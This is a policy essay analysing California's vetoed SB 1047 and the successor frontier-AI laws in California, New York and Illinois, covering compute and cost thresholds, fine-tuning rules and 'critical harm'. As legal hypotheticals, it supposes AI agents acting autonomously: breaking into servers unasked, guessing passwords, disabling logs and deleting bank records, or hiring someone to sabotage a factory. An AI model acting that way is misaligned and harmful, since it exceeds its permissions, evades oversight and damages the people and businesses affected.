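# California's SB 1047, its veto and the frontier AI laws that followed: what should make a law on powerful AI models apply

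## What a legal trigger is, and the four bills in outline

SB 1047 was a California bill on the safety of the largest artificial intelligence models. It would have required the companies that train such models to guard against catastrophic misuse and malfunction, regardless of who used the model or why. The state legislature passed it in August 2024, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. Since then, three states have enacted laws on the same subject. California passed SB 53, New York passed the RAISE Act, and Illinois passed SB 315. All four bills apply to a developer only if it trains a model with more than a set amount of computing power, and much of the debate about them is over whether that is a sensible threshold. SB 1047 would also have required operators of large computing clusters to check the identity of any customer using enough computing power to train such a model.

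In his veto message, Newsom (2024) presented a choice between regulating a model based on the cost and number of computations needed to build it and regulating it based on "the system's actual risks regardless of these factors". He thought SB 1047 relied too heavily on size, but the bill used both size and risk. Computing power and cost decided which models it covered. The developer of a covered model then had to test whether the model could cause grave harm, and the result affected whether the developer could release it. Any judgement of the bill or its successors has to treat coverage and release as separate decisions.

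### Coverage, duty and incident

A trigger is a condition in a law that, when met, makes a duty, ban or penalty apply. For instance, income above a certain level triggers the duty to file a tax return. Laws on powerful AI models have three kinds of trigger, and SB 1047 contains all three. The bill's text is available in AGORA, an online archive of AI legislation, as *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024).

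A coverage trigger determines which models or companies a law applies to. SB 1047 based its coverage trigger on both the number of operations used in training and a dollar cost. A duty trigger determines when a covered developer must act. Before releasing a covered model, SB 1047 required the developer to assess whether it was "reasonably capable of causing or materially enabling a critical harm", the bill's term for mass casualties and comparably grave damage, and barred release if the risk was unreasonable. An incident trigger is an event that the developer must report to the state. SB 1047 gave developers 72 hours to tell the Attorney General if, for example, someone stole a model's weights (the learned numbers that make up the model) and the theft demonstrably raised the risk of critical harm.

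These conditions apply in sequence, so the coverage trigger matters much more than the others. A developer below the coverage threshold need not run the test or file the report, however dangerous its model. For example, SB 53, as reproduced in AGORA's *California Senate Bill 53* (2025), requires a developer to report a critical safety incident within 15 days if the incident involves a frontier model, meaning a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 operations. For smaller general-purpose models, reporting is "encouraged, but not required".

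Mistakes in some triggers are also more serious than mistakes in others. A badly drawn duty trigger gives the wrong answer about a model that somebody has at least examined, whereas a badly drawn coverage trigger leaves nobody with a legal duty to examine the model. Incident triggers don't require anyone to forecast danger, but they apply only after something has gone wrong.

### Intent and capability

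Triggers can also be based on intent or capability. An intent-based trigger depends on a person's purpose or state of mind. Anyone may own a crowbar, for example, but in many places it is an offence to carry one with intent to burgle a house, and the prosecutor has to prove that intent. A capability-based trigger depends on what a thing can do. A quarry company needs a licence to hold explosives, even if everyone agrees that it only means to break rock, because of the damage explosives could do in an accident or in the wrong hands.

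The burglary rule doesn't burden honest owners, but it requires the state to establish what someone intended, usually after the event. Licensing applies earlier and needs no evidence of motive, but it burdens many holders who would never do harm. It makes most sense where a single misuse would be very destructive and few people need the material. A fair way to state the disagreement over SB 1047 is to ask whether the largest AI models are more like explosives or crowbars in these respects.

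American law already deals with much AI misuse through offences that require intent. On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which directs the Justice Department to prioritise AI-facilitated cybercrime under existing statutes, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Linklaters' *New U.S. AI executive order favors tech innovation while prioritizing security* says the order creates no new offences. The existing statutes cover unauthorised access to computers, wire fraud and identity fraud, so they apply to a person who uses a model to break into a network.

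They fit much less well when the model does it unasked. Suppose a user gives a model a harmless task, and the model breaks into another company's servers while completing it. The developer knew nothing about the intrusion, and no person intended it. Lawyers could still argue about negligence, but a prosecutor cannot charge a model. A rule that requires a guilty purpose may therefore not apply, while a rule based on what the model can do, or on what it did, still applies.

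SB 1047 handled this case with a hypothetical. Its definition of critical harm included harm caused by a model that acts with limited human oversight and whose conduct would amount to a crime of intent, recklessness or gross negligence "if committed by a human". The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), the RAISE Act as first passed, has a similar clause. In both texts, reportable incidents also include a model "autonomously engaging in behavior other than at the request of a user", if the incident points to a raised risk of critical harm. The hypothetical removes only part of the difficulty. Theft differs from taking something by mistake because of the taker's state of mind, so somebody would still have to decide what the model was doing, in some sense, on purpose.

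Intent still matters in these laws. SB 53 excuses a false statement about catastrophic risk if the company made it reasonably and in good faith. It also counts as a frontier developer anyone who has started a training run and "intends to use" enough computing power to cross the threshold. But that is an intention to train a large model, not to do harm, and people's motives for building or using a model don't affect whether SB 53 covers it.

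### Training compute and the figure 10^26

A capability-based trigger needs a way to tell what a system can do. Regulators can test the system directly or rely on a stand-in. All four bills use a stand-in to determine what they cover: training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model.

A modern AI model is a very large set of numbers called weights. During training, computers repeatedly run examples through the model, compare its output with the desired output, and adjust the weights slightly to reduce the error. These steps consist of multiplications and additions, which engineers can count. The usual unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) distinguishes FLOP, the number of calculations in a whole training run, from FLOPS, the number that hardware performs per second, and treats FLOP as a proxy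 for a model's potential capabilities. A common rule of thumb for language models estimates training FLOP as six times the number of weights times the number of tokens (word fragments) in the training data. By that rule, training a model with one trillion weights on 17 trillion tokens takes just over 10^26 FLOP.

Fine-tuning is one of two common techniques that make the operation count a less reliable guide to capability. SB 1047 defined it as adjusting the weights of a trained model "by exposing it to additional data". A hospital might fine-tune a model to summarise patient records, and somebody else might fine-tune the same model to stop it refusing requests. Because fine-tuning starts from a trained model, it can add few operations and still produce a very capable system.

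Distillation trains a smaller model on the outputs of a larger one to give it similar abilities. The 2025 text of New York's RAISE Act defines it as any supervised learning technique that uses a larger model, or its output, to train a smaller one "with similar or equivalent capabilities". The smaller model's own training compute may fall far below a threshold that the larger model passed. Legislators therefore included some distilled models in the 2025 definition of a frontier model, but the 2026 amendment removed them.

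The figure 10^26 comes from Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed on 30 October 2023. Section 4.2 directed the Secretary of Commerce to make companies report to the federal government on their training of powerful "dual-use" models, the security of the weights, and the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to draw dangerous behaviour out of a model (Federal Register, 2023). Until the Secretary defined which models counted, the duty would apply to any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 if the training data consisted mainly of biological sequences. It would also apply to any computing cluster with a theoretical capacity of 10^20 operations per second. A cluster running at that rate would take about eleven and a half days to reach 10^26 operations.

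So the threshold began as a stopgap, and it triggered only a duty to report. The section doesn't explain the choice of number, and *Data-Centric AI Governance* (2024), a critique of rules based on model size, calls it arbitrary. The threshold was above the training compute of the well-known models of the day. The same paper lists estimates of 2.2 × 10^25 operations for OpenAI's GPT-4 and 3.9 × 10^24 for Anthropic's Claude 2, so the threshold was roughly 4.5 and 26 times their training compute, respectively.

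A more modest argument for a compute threshold does not require it to mark the point where danger starts. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) separates thresholds set in compute, in capability and in risk, and argues that none can replace the others. Compute is relatively easy to measure, so it can serve as an "initial filter" for deciding which models deserve a closer look. It therefore belongs at the coverage stage, but is a poor basis for deciding what a developer must then do. Heim and Koessler noted in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) that regulators were relying on compute thresholds more and more while academics had written little about them.

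President Trump rescinded the Biden order on 20 January 2025, but by July of that year *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) described its 10^26 threshold as an emerging standard for additional scrutiny. All four state bills include that threshold, but none adopted the order's lower one for biological models.

### The four bills

| Bill | Passed | Governor's decision | In force |
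|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (California) | August 2024 | Vetoed 29 September 2024 | Never |
| SB 53 (California) | September 2025 | Signed 29 September 2025 | 1 January 2026 |
| RAISE Act (New York) | June 2025; amendment March 2026 | Signed 19 December 2025; amendment signed 27 March 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
| SB 315 (Illinois) | May 2026 | Signed 6 July 2026 | 1 January 2027; some duties from 1 January 2028 |

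SB 1047 would have required the most of developers. Before training a covered model, they would have needed a written safety protocol, protection against theft and tampering, and the ability to shut the model down completely. Outside auditors would have checked their compliance every year from 2026. The bill would also have banned them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm.

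SB 53, which Newsom signed exactly a year after the veto, is mainly a disclosure law. Large developers, defined by revenue, must publish a frontier AI framework, a document in which they set their own capability thresholds and safeguards. They must also summarise their risk assessments whenever they deploy a new frontier model. Nothing in SB 53 forbids the release of a model because it is too dangerous, but a large developer that breaks its own framework faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation.

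New York made the same change within a single act. The June 2025 version was close to SB 1047 and barred a large developer from deploying a frontier model if that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul then negotiated an amendment with lawmakers. The amended text, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, replaces the original article with one that drops the ban and follows SB 53 in long passages, though it gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, where California allows 15 days. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley, sets out the chronology but mistakenly lists the compute threshold among the amendment's additions. The 2025 text already had the 10^26 threshold, paired with a cost test, and the amendment added the revenue test.

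The last of the four bills, Illinois's SB 315, cleared the legislature at the end of May 2026 (LegiScan, *IL SB0315*, 2026), and Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 6 July. The engrossed text, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, has the same compute and revenue tests as the California and New York laws. Its main addition, as Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* notes, is a yearly independent audit of large developers, starting in 2028. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) regards the three enacted laws as similar enough to form a de facto national standard, because the leading developers operate across the country.

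After vetoing SB 1047, Newsom thus signed a law that kept the threshold he had questioned. The requirements for developers that cross it changed far more.

### A yardstick

A good trigger covers dangerous systems and exempts harmless ones, but moving a threshold to reduce one kind of error usually increases the other. On the estimates above, a threshold of 10^24 instead of 10^26 would have covered Claude 2, an ordinary chatbot by the standards of 2023. A higher threshold exempts more companies but also misses more models that could be dangerous. California's legislators acknowledged this risk in the findings of SB 53, which say that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may in future pose significant catastrophic risk and require further legislation.

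SB 53 also contains some practical standards for coverage triggers. Section 22757.14 requires California's Department of Technology to review the act's definitions of frontier model, frontier developer and large frontier developer by 1 January 2027 and every year after that. The department must consider how far a developer can know, before it starts to train or deploy a model, whether the law will cover it. It must also consider how complicated that determination is and whether people other than the developer can verify it. It would be odd to require the same advance knowledge for a duty trigger, since nobody has safety test results before there is a model to test.

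The practical tests conflict with the main aim. Compute does well on the practical tests because a company plans the size of a training run in advance, the rule is a single number, and outsiders can at least estimate the total from the chips and time used. Its weakness is accuracy, since a count of operations is only a stand-in for what a model can do. A user's intent works badly as a coverage trigger because a developer cannot know it before training or prove it to an outsider afterwards.

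Measured capability comes closest to the "actual risks" in Newsom's question, but its weakness is the opposite of compute's. Under Executive Order 14409, federal agencies are to decide whether a system is a "covered frontier model" by benchmarking its cyber capabilities. The Congressional Research Service's summary does not mention the system's size. But the benchmarking process is classified, and Linklaters warns developers that they may not know the criteria. A secret threshold is easier to defend in the federal scheme because the scheme is voluntary. A state would find it much harder to justify penalties based on a threshold that developers could not see.

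## Training compute and cost as SB 1047's test of coverage

SB 1047 would have covered a new AI model if its training took more than 10^26 operations and the computing power cost more than $100 million. It would also have covered a model made by fine-tuning a covered model, if the fine-tuning took at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million. The definition, in section 22602 of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), required both the compute and cost thresholds to be met in each case.

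SB 1047 would have required developers to estimate the cost of training by pricing the computation at the average market rate for cloud computing (chips rented in someone else's data centre) when training began. Companies that owned their chips or had negotiated a discount would have used the same rate, and salaries and data would not have counted. From 2026, the dollar figures would have risen each year with California's consumer price index.

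Neither test depended on the model's purpose, so a large enough weather or protein model would have counted. SB 53, by contrast, applies only to general-purpose models. At a hearing on SB 1047 on 18 June 2024, a lobbyist for the state's life sciences industry mentioned talks with the bill author's staff about an exemption, according to the transcript in CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2024), but the bill's final text does not include one.

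### The capability tests in the early drafts

State Senator Scott Wiener of San Francisco wrote the bill. His March 2024 draft had no cost test, and it covered some models trained with fewer than 10^26 operations. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024) quotes the clause, which covered a model trained with enough computing power that a developer could reasonably expect "similar or greater performance" to that of a model trained with more than 10^26 operations in 2024. Performance was measured by the benchmarks commonly used for state-of-the-art models.

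Because training methods improve, a clause in an early draft of SB 1047 would have covered any model as capable as one trained with 10^26 operations in 2024. If a company used better methods in 2026 to reach that capability with only 4 × 10^25 operations, the early draft would have covered its model, but the final bill would not. Since the comparison was fixed at 2024, the clause would have covered smaller and smaller training runs as methods got better.

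The clause was also hard to apply. The committee complained of "a lack of clarity" and asked who would decide which benchmarks were the common ones. A developer would also have had to compare its planned model with one that, as far as anyone knew, nobody had built, since by Wiener's own account the largest models of the day had used only about 10^25 operations. The committee did not raise this problem. The AI Alliance, a group of companies and developers that favours open models, objected to the "undefined benchmarks" in an open letter. THE Journal's *California AI Regulation Bill Moves to Assembly Vote with Key Amendments* (2024) still quoted that letter in August, more than two months after Wiener had deleted the clause.

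The early drafts also used capability to exempt models. A developer could avoid most of the bill's duties by making a "positive safety determination", a finding that it could reasonably exclude the possibility that its model had, or came close to having, a hazardous capability. In the spring Wiener renamed this the "limited duty exemption". Opponents called the new version largely a shift in terminology in a letter published by the software trade group SIIA (2024). By June a developer could claim the exemption before training if it expected the model to score lower than a comparison model on all the relevant benchmarks and to be no more capable in general. The comparison model had to either fall below the coverage threshold and plainly lack hazardous capabilities, or already have the exemption. The developer certified its claim under penalty of perjury.

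On 5 June 2024 (LegiScan, *CA SB1047*, 2024), Wiener amended the bill to remove the equal-performance clause and add the $100 million test. He had announced the cost test at a town hall, where he said, "We're not looking to cover startups", according to Transformer's report *Wiener*. According to MultiState's *California Narrows Its Model-Level AI Proposal*, the amendment responded to critics who expected many models to pass 10^26 operations before long and feared that the performance clause would gradually draw in smaller developers.

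Two weeks later, at the 18 June hearing, Wiener accepted the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's proposal to abolish the exemption. The committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024) gives two reasons. One came from the California Chamber of Commerce, which called the exemption a catch-22 because a developer could not know whether a model was safe without training it, and could not train it without first deciding that it was safe. This argument was weak, because the Senate Judiciary Committee had already answered it in April. A developer without a safety determination could train the model with safeguards in place, then test the finished model and try again to make the determination. By June, making the determination before training was also optional.

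The committee's other reason was that the bill assumed models above a certain amount of compute are inherently risky, so it made little sense to exempt some of them. That reasoning is at least consistent with a compute threshold. But the committee conceded in the same analysis that models trained with 10^26 operations "may end up being completely harmless". Under the amended bill, the developer of a harmless model above the threshold would still have had to write a safety protocol, build a shutdown capability and, in the final version, pay for yearly audits.

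Within a month, amendments had removed both the clause that covered models based on their capability and the clause that exempted models on that basis, so coverage now depended only on training inputs.

### What $100 million buys

The cost test seemed to change little when Wiener added it. Foley's *California Dreamin SB 1047 AI Innovation* (2024), a law firm's note on the July text, described 10^26 operations and $100 million as similar thresholds, because that much computing cost roughly $100 million. They would not have stayed similar for long, as a worked example shows.

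Take a chip with a peak speed of 10^15 operations per second. Chips in a large training run spend much of their time waiting for data or for one another, so assume that they achieve 40% of their peak speed, or 4 × 10^14 operations per second. The calculation then runs:

- 10^26 ÷ (4 × 10^14) = 2.5 × 10^11 chip-seconds
- 2.5 × 10^11 ÷ 3,600 = about 69.4 million chip-hours

A training run of just over 10^26 operations takes a little over three months on 30,000 chips. At $2 per chip-hour, the run costs about $139 million and the bill covers the model. At any price under $1.44, the same run costs less than $100 million, and the bill does not cover the model unless the developer uses enough additional compute to pass that amount.

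| Price per chip-hour | Cost of 10^26 operations | Compute above which the bill applies |
|---|---|---|
| $2.00 | $139 million | 10^26 |
| $1.44 | $100 million | 10^26 |
| $1.00 | $69 million | 1.44 × 10^26 |
| $0.50 | $35 million | 2.88 × 10^26 |

A training run can get cheaper even if chip rental prices don't fall. If a new chip is twice as fast and rents for the same $2, the price per operation halves, so a run of 10^26 operations costs half as much, about $69 million. The yearly inflation adjustment would have slightly widened the gap between the cost of a run and the dollar threshold, because it raised the threshold in line with consumer prices while computing got cheaper.

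The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz pointed this out in *SB 1047 Is Weakened* as soon as the amendment appeared. He argued that the old bill would have grown stronger over time, while the new one would grow weaker, perhaps within the year. He cited rough estimates by Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, who had put the cost of 10^26 operations at $70 million, or $110 million on rented A100s, an older chip. Those two figures fall on either side of the $100 million threshold. The bill required the developer's assessment to be reasonable but did not specify which chips to price or what utilisation to assume, so two honest developers planning the same run could have disagreed about whether the law covered them. At $2 per chip-hour, the run in the example costs about $111 million at 50% utilisation and $185 million at 30%.

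Mowshowitz thought this might not have mattered much, because the leading companies would soon spend far more than $100 million on a single run, and anyone who spent less would be building something weaker than models that already existed. That is reassuring if only the most advanced models of the day are dangerous. But if a given level of ability is dangerous in itself, the cost test is a bigger problem, because it would have exempted later developers once they could reach that level for less than $100 million. The Assembly committee wrote that if the cost of a 10^26 model fell below $100 million and such models proved broadly capable of critical harm, the Legislature might have to change the figure itself.

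The same market prices were also used to calculate the maximum penalties for the most serious violations, those that caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety. A court could impose up to 10% of the cost of the training compute for a first violation and 30% for a later one. In the $139 million example, the maximum for a first violation is about $14 million.

### Fine-tuned models and derivatives

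Companies and individuals constantly adapt models that other people have trained, so the bill had to settle who answered for the result. Its solution was to sort adapted models into new covered models and "covered model derivatives". Anyone who fine-tuned a covered model above both thresholds, 3 × 10^25 operations and $10 million, became the developer of a new covered model and took on the full set of duties. Derivatives stayed with the original developer. They included unmodified copies, copies combined with other software, copies changed by some means other than fine-tuning, and some copies with a smaller amount of fine-tuning. (SB 53 later took a different approach and counts a model's original training and its later fine-tuning together.)

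The bill's limit on how much compute a fine-tuner could use before it, rather than the original developer, became responsible for the model changed several times. The early drafts set no limit, so the original developer could have remained responsible for a model that somebody else had largely rebuilt. The 5 June amendments made the fine-tuner responsible once it used more than 25% of the original training compute. The fine-tuner had to know the original figure to apply that rule, so the amendments required the developer to supply enough information to work it out. Two weeks later, the committee's amendments replaced the percentage with a fixed limit of 3 × 10^25 operations. For a model trained with 1.2 × 10^26 operations, the two rules set the same limit. For one trained with 10^27, the fixed limit is only 3% of the original compute, so responsibility would have passed to the fine-tuner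 much sooner than under the 25% rule.

The committee doubted that even the new figure made sense. A leaked and possibly unreliable report said GPT-4 had trained on 13 trillion tokens, 65 million times the roughly 200,000 tokens in the 50 to 100 fine-tuning examples after which, according to OpenAI's guidance, a model's behaviour starts to change. An outsider could therefore alter a model considerably without coming near the threshold, though not necessarily in a dangerous way. The original developer would have had to guard against all such changes, and the committee wrote that it was "not clear that this is possible".

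Wiener added the $10 million test in August. Nathan Calvin's *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, written on behalf of the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, one of the bill's sponsors, explains that anyone who spent less than $10 million on fine-tuning was not a developer and had no obligations, and that no agency could change this. The test was meant to reassure people who work with open models, which anyone can download and modify. Such a model may already have had an unknown amount of fine-tuning before its release, so the August text also made clear that people had duties only if they did the full threshold amount of fine-tuning themselves. In the example above, 3 × 10^25 operations cost about $42 million, so at those prices only the compute figure affects who is covered. The dollar figure would have started to matter if prices fell by three-quarters or the state lowered the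 compute figure.

The June version of SB 1047 counted any copy of a covered model fine-tuned with no more than 3 × 10^25 operations as a derivative. The final August version also requires, in this clause, a cost that "exceeds ten million dollars." Under a literal reading, a copy fine-tuned for $50,000 is therefore too cheap to be either a new covered model or a derivative. Nobody would seem to be responsible for it, even if the fine-tuning was meant to remove the model's safeguards.

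Supporters instead read the bill as placing no duties on a small fine-tuner and leaving the original developer's duties in place. Calvin wrote that if a bad actor turned a safe model into a dangerous one, the original developer would be liable only if its model had materially enabled the harm. If the bad actor could just as easily have built a dangerous model from scratch, the developer would not be responsible. He did not suggest that a cheap modification would release the developer from responsibility.

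Other parts of the bill favour the supporters. Before training, a developer had to describe how its tests would assess the risks of "post-training modifications", a term that expressly included fine-tuning and the removal of safeguards and set no minimum cost. Before release, it had to assess whether the covered model itself could cause or materially enable a critical harm. A model that anyone could make dangerous for $50,000 would arguably fail that assessment, whatever the legal status of the modified copy. The bill also directed courts to construe it liberally to achieve its purposes.

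The literal reading would have caused more trouble when a developer modified its own model. If a company had trained a covered model, fine-tuned it for $5 million and released only the fine-tuned version, that version would have been neither a covered model nor a covered model's derivative, so the ban on releasing dangerous models would not have applied to it. In June the Assembly committee had closed a very similar loophole, which would have let a developer escape most of the bill by copying its model onto different hardware and calling the copy a derivative. Wiener seems unlikely to have meant to open another in August. Most plausibly, a drafter copied the cost phrase from the definition of a covered model, where it limits who becomes a developer, into a clause where it had a different effect. Because the bill was vetoed, no court had to decide what the clause meant.

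### Who could change the numbers

SB 1047 required California's Government Operations Agency to issue regulations updating the compute thresholds for training and fine-tuning by 1 January 2027, and every year after that. The new thresholds had to reflect technical developments, the scientific literature and widely accepted standards, and to apply to models that posed a significant risk of critical harm. If the agency had missed the deadline, the original thresholds would have stayed in force.

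A new nine-member Board of Frontier Models would have had to approve any regulation before it took effect. The Governor would have appointed five members, subject to Senate confirmation: one from the open-source community, one from the AI industry, and one expert each in weapons of mass destruction, AI safety and the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure. Legislative leaders would have chosen the other four. Members could not have a financial interest in any company the board regulated, so the industry member could hardly have come from one of the large developers.

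The June committee amendments gave a new Frontier Model Division the power to update the compute threshold. At the hearing, the California Chamber of Commerce objected to letting an agency change it. Wiener removed the division from the bill in August and gave the power to an existing agency. Neither body could change the dollar figures. The committee presented this limit as a safeguard, since only the Legislature could extend the bill to models that cost less than $100 million.

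The agency could always have narrowed the law's coverage by raising the compute threshold, but lowering it would have done very little to widen coverage, because a model also had to meet the fixed dollar test. In the example, $100 million at $2 per chip-hour buys 7.2 × 10^25 operations, so lowering the threshold below that figure would have covered no additional models. At $1 per chip-hour, any cut from 10^26 would have had no effect.

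The committee justified the update power partly by suggesting that better data and designs might one day make a model trained with 10^25 operations dangerous. It noted that the European Union had set a comparable threshold at that level. But a run of that size costs about $14 million in the example, which is below the bill's cost threshold, so the law would not have covered it even if the agency had lowered the compute threshold to 10^25. The state would have needed a new statute to cover the case that most clearly called for an update.

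The evidence the agency had to consider was skewed in the same direction. One required factor was the computing power used to train "covered models" that had been identified as reasonably likely to cause critical harm. A dangerous model below the threshold was not a covered model, so this factor excluded it, although the agency could have taken it into account through the scientific literature.

### The argument over using a stand-in

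In a statement that the Senate Judiciary Committee printed, Wiener defended counting operations on the ground that a model's average performance rises predictably with training compute, though its performance on any single task is harder to predict. He argued that models trained with about 10^25 operations already showed warning signs and that nobody could rule out hazardous capabilities in the next generation, so it was prudent to start testing above 10^26. On this argument, the threshold marks the limit of past experience, and a model above it may well be safe.

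Counting operations also suited the way the bill worked. Several duties applied before training began, so developers had to know in advance whether the law covered them. Cloud companies also needed to know, because they had to check the identity of customers training at that scale. They can see how many chips a customer rents and for how long, but not how the customer's unfinished model will score on a benchmark.

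Covington's *California Legislature Passes Landmark AI Safety Legislation* (2024) describes the cost test as a way to spare small firms. The test did keep them out of the bill's direct coverage, since a startup that spends $100 million on one training run is not small. At the June hearing, the representative of a San Diego weather-forecasting company acknowledged that the bill would not cover its model but still objected. He argued that rules for the largest models would reduce investment, and that companies like his could suffer if the state shut down a big model they had built on.

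Industry groups, led by the California Chamber of Commerce, objected that the bill equated size with risk. They told the Senate committee in April that smaller or weaker models could be more dangerous than large ones, so the definition was "simultaneously overly broad and too narrow". This is an accurate description of the compute test, since an operation count measures only what goes into a model.

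But in the same passage, the same groups complained that there was "little to no certainty" about what the definition meant in practice. It is hard to satisfy both complaints at once, because the equal-performance clause, which based coverage on a model's ability rather than its size, was also the vaguest part of the definition. Wiener deleted it, which made coverage far more predictable but left the bill more exposed to the charge that it regulated size. The Chamber was still calling the thresholds arbitrary in June.

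Ari Kagan of Economic Security California Action, another of the bill's sponsors, gave a partial answer at Wiener's town hall. He said the size threshold picked out a very small number of companies, which then had to test their models for a narrow set of extreme risks. He said their duties after testing would be "proportional to the amount of risk you're seeing".

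## Critical harm and the duties that depended on a model's capability

Once a model met SB 1047's compute and cost tests, its developer's main duties concerned the risk of "critical harm". The final text in AGORA lists four kinds. In each case, a covered model or a derivative of one had to cause or "materially enable" the harm:

- mass casualties from the creation or use of a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
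- mass casualties, or at least $500 million in damage, from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure that a model carries out or gives precise instructions for
- mass casualties, or at least $500 million in damage, from a model that acts with limited human oversight, if its conduct kills, badly injures or destroys property and would be a serious enough crime "if committed by a human"
- other grave harms to public safety and security of comparable severity

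The bill does not define mass casualties. The weapons clause sets no dollar threshold as an alternative, so a radioactive device that closed a port for a year without killing anyone would have counted only if it qualified under the catch-all clause at the end. The cyberattack clause was limited to critical infrastructure, meaning systems whose loss would have a debilitating effect on security, the economy, health or safety in California, so it would probably not have covered a hacker who used a model to do $600 million of damage to a film studio.

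Motive is irrelevant, so shutting down a power grid is the same critical harm whether a teenager does it on a dare or a foreign army does it as an act of war.

In the comments on Zvi Mowshowitz's *Guide to SB 1047*, a close reading of the near-final bill, one reader argued that courts could easily stretch the catch-all, while another was confident that they would follow the text. The word "comparable" sets a minimum severity, which excludes a biased hiring tool or a libellous chatbot, but it doesn't limit how the harm comes about.

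### What did not count

The bill excluded three kinds of harm from critical harm. The first was harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find in public sources other than a covered model. The second was harm from a larger piece of software containing a covered model, if the model had not materially contributed to the software's ability to do the harm. The third was harm that the developer's own creation, storage, use or release of the model had not caused or materially enabled. Because storage was on that list, a developer could still be held responsible for harm done with a stolen model.

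The exclusion for public information replaced a much wider one. The April draft, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), counted a harm only if it would be "significantly more difficult to cause without access to a covered model". The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection objected in June that the bill might not cover a robot that went on a stabbing spree, because its creator could have stabbed people just as easily without it. The committee's amendment limited the comparison to information.

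The committee called its own amendment imperfect. It thought AI models would in effect get the protections that the federal statute Section 230 gives websites for material their users post. It also noted that information found online might have come from another advanced model. The final text partly solves the second problem by not counting covered models as sources, although it may be hard to tell who or what wrote an anonymous post.

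### "If committed by a human"

Most crimes combine a prohibited act with a guilty state of mind, and there is no accepted way to establish an AI model's state of mind, or whether it has one. The clause on autonomous conduct avoids this problem by treating the conduct as if a human had committed it. A court would not have needed expert evidence on machine consciousness, and a developer could not have escaped the clause by arguing that software cannot form intent. The comparison with crime served only to separate grave misconduct from other kinds of damage. It did not make the model a defendant, and the final version of SB 1047 had no criminal penalties.

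The wording of the comparison changed several times before the final text:

| Version | What the model's conduct had to amount to |
|---|---|
| April 2024 | Anything that "would violate the Penal Code if undertaken by a human" |
| 5 June 2024 | Anything that would violate the Penal Code if undertaken by a human "with the necessary mental state", if it also hurt someone or involved theft of, or harm to, property |
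| Committee amendments, June 2024 | A serious or violent felony if undertaken by a human "with the requisite mental state" |
| Final | A Penal Code crime requiring intent, recklessness or gross negligence, "if committed by a human" |

The April version covered any breach of the Penal Code, including offences that require no guilty mind. The committee's amendments narrowed the clause to a category of offences listed in California law, such as murder, arson and robbery, so it might not have covered a model that stole $500 million by computer fraud. The final version would cover that theft, as well as soliciting or aiding a crime, for instance when a model hires a person online to sabotage a factory.

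None of this settles what state of mind a court should attribute to the hypothetical person. Suppose an agent (a model that uses software tools to carry out tasks by itself) manages a bank's records and deletes them because it has misread an instruction, causing a $500 million loss. On one reading, the court assumes a guilty mind, and the deletion counts because a human who did it on purpose would have committed a crime. Both June wordings supported this reading. But almost any destructive act is a crime if done deliberately, so an honest accident would count just as much as sabotage, and the reference to intent would exclude very little.

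A court could instead infer the state of mind from the conduct, as courts do with human defendants. If the agent had guessed passwords, turned off the logs and then deleted the records, the court would conclude that a person who did those things knew they were forbidden. The clause would not apply if the agent had misread an instruction, because the court would conclude that a person in its position had made a mistake. This reading fits the final text better, since the words "with the requisite mental state" are no longer in it, but the drafters may have cut them only because they seemed redundant.

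Inferring a mental state from a model's conduct is also difficult because such inferences rely on what we know about people. A person who tries ten thousand passwords has had time to reflect, but a model may try them in seconds because its training rewarded finishing the task. A court would also have to decide what the imaginary human knew, which could be only the instructions the model received or everything in its training data, probably including the relevant law.

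Gross negligence is easier to apply to a model because it depends largely on how far conduct falls short of a careful person's. A court could judge that without deciding what the model intended. But crimes of gross negligence mostly concern death and injury, so a court would usually still have had to consider intent if the loss was purely financial.

The catch-all might have covered some cases that failed this test. If an agent wiped out the bank's records by mistake, the Attorney General could have argued that the loss was a grave harm of comparable severity, regardless of what mental state a human doing the same thing would have had. The developer would have replied that the Legislature had deliberately left accidents out of the clause on autonomous conduct, and that a vague phrase should not be read to include them. The developer's argument seems slightly better to me under ordinary statutory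 interpretation, but the question would have been open.

California legislators faced a similar problem in 2025 with AB 316, a bill on civil lawsuits. Responsibility in tort law depends on human action, so a defendant might argue that an AI system's independence absolves them, according to an analysis of the bill published by the California Legislature. AB 316 bars developers and users from raising that defence, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. The bill doesn't classify what the AI did, so it doesn't have to imagine a human doing the same thing. SB 53 kept SB 1047's comparison with a human but names particular crimes, as the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Artificial intelligence models* (2025) shows.

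### From coverage to capability

SB 1047 would have required developers of every covered model, however harmless, to have cybersecurity protections, a safety protocol, yearly audits and the ability to carry out a full shutdown. A full shutdown meant stopping the training run, the model and any derivatives, but only where the developer controlled them, so copies of an open model on other people's computers did not count. Developers would also have had to consider whether a shutdown might disrupt critical infrastructure. A senior officer would have had to sign an annual statement of compliance to the Attorney General.

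Even these duties varied somewhat with risk. Cybersecurity had to be appropriate to the model's dangers, and the protocol had to set out the conditions for a shutdown. A developer with good evidence that its model was harmless could have kept both fairly simple.

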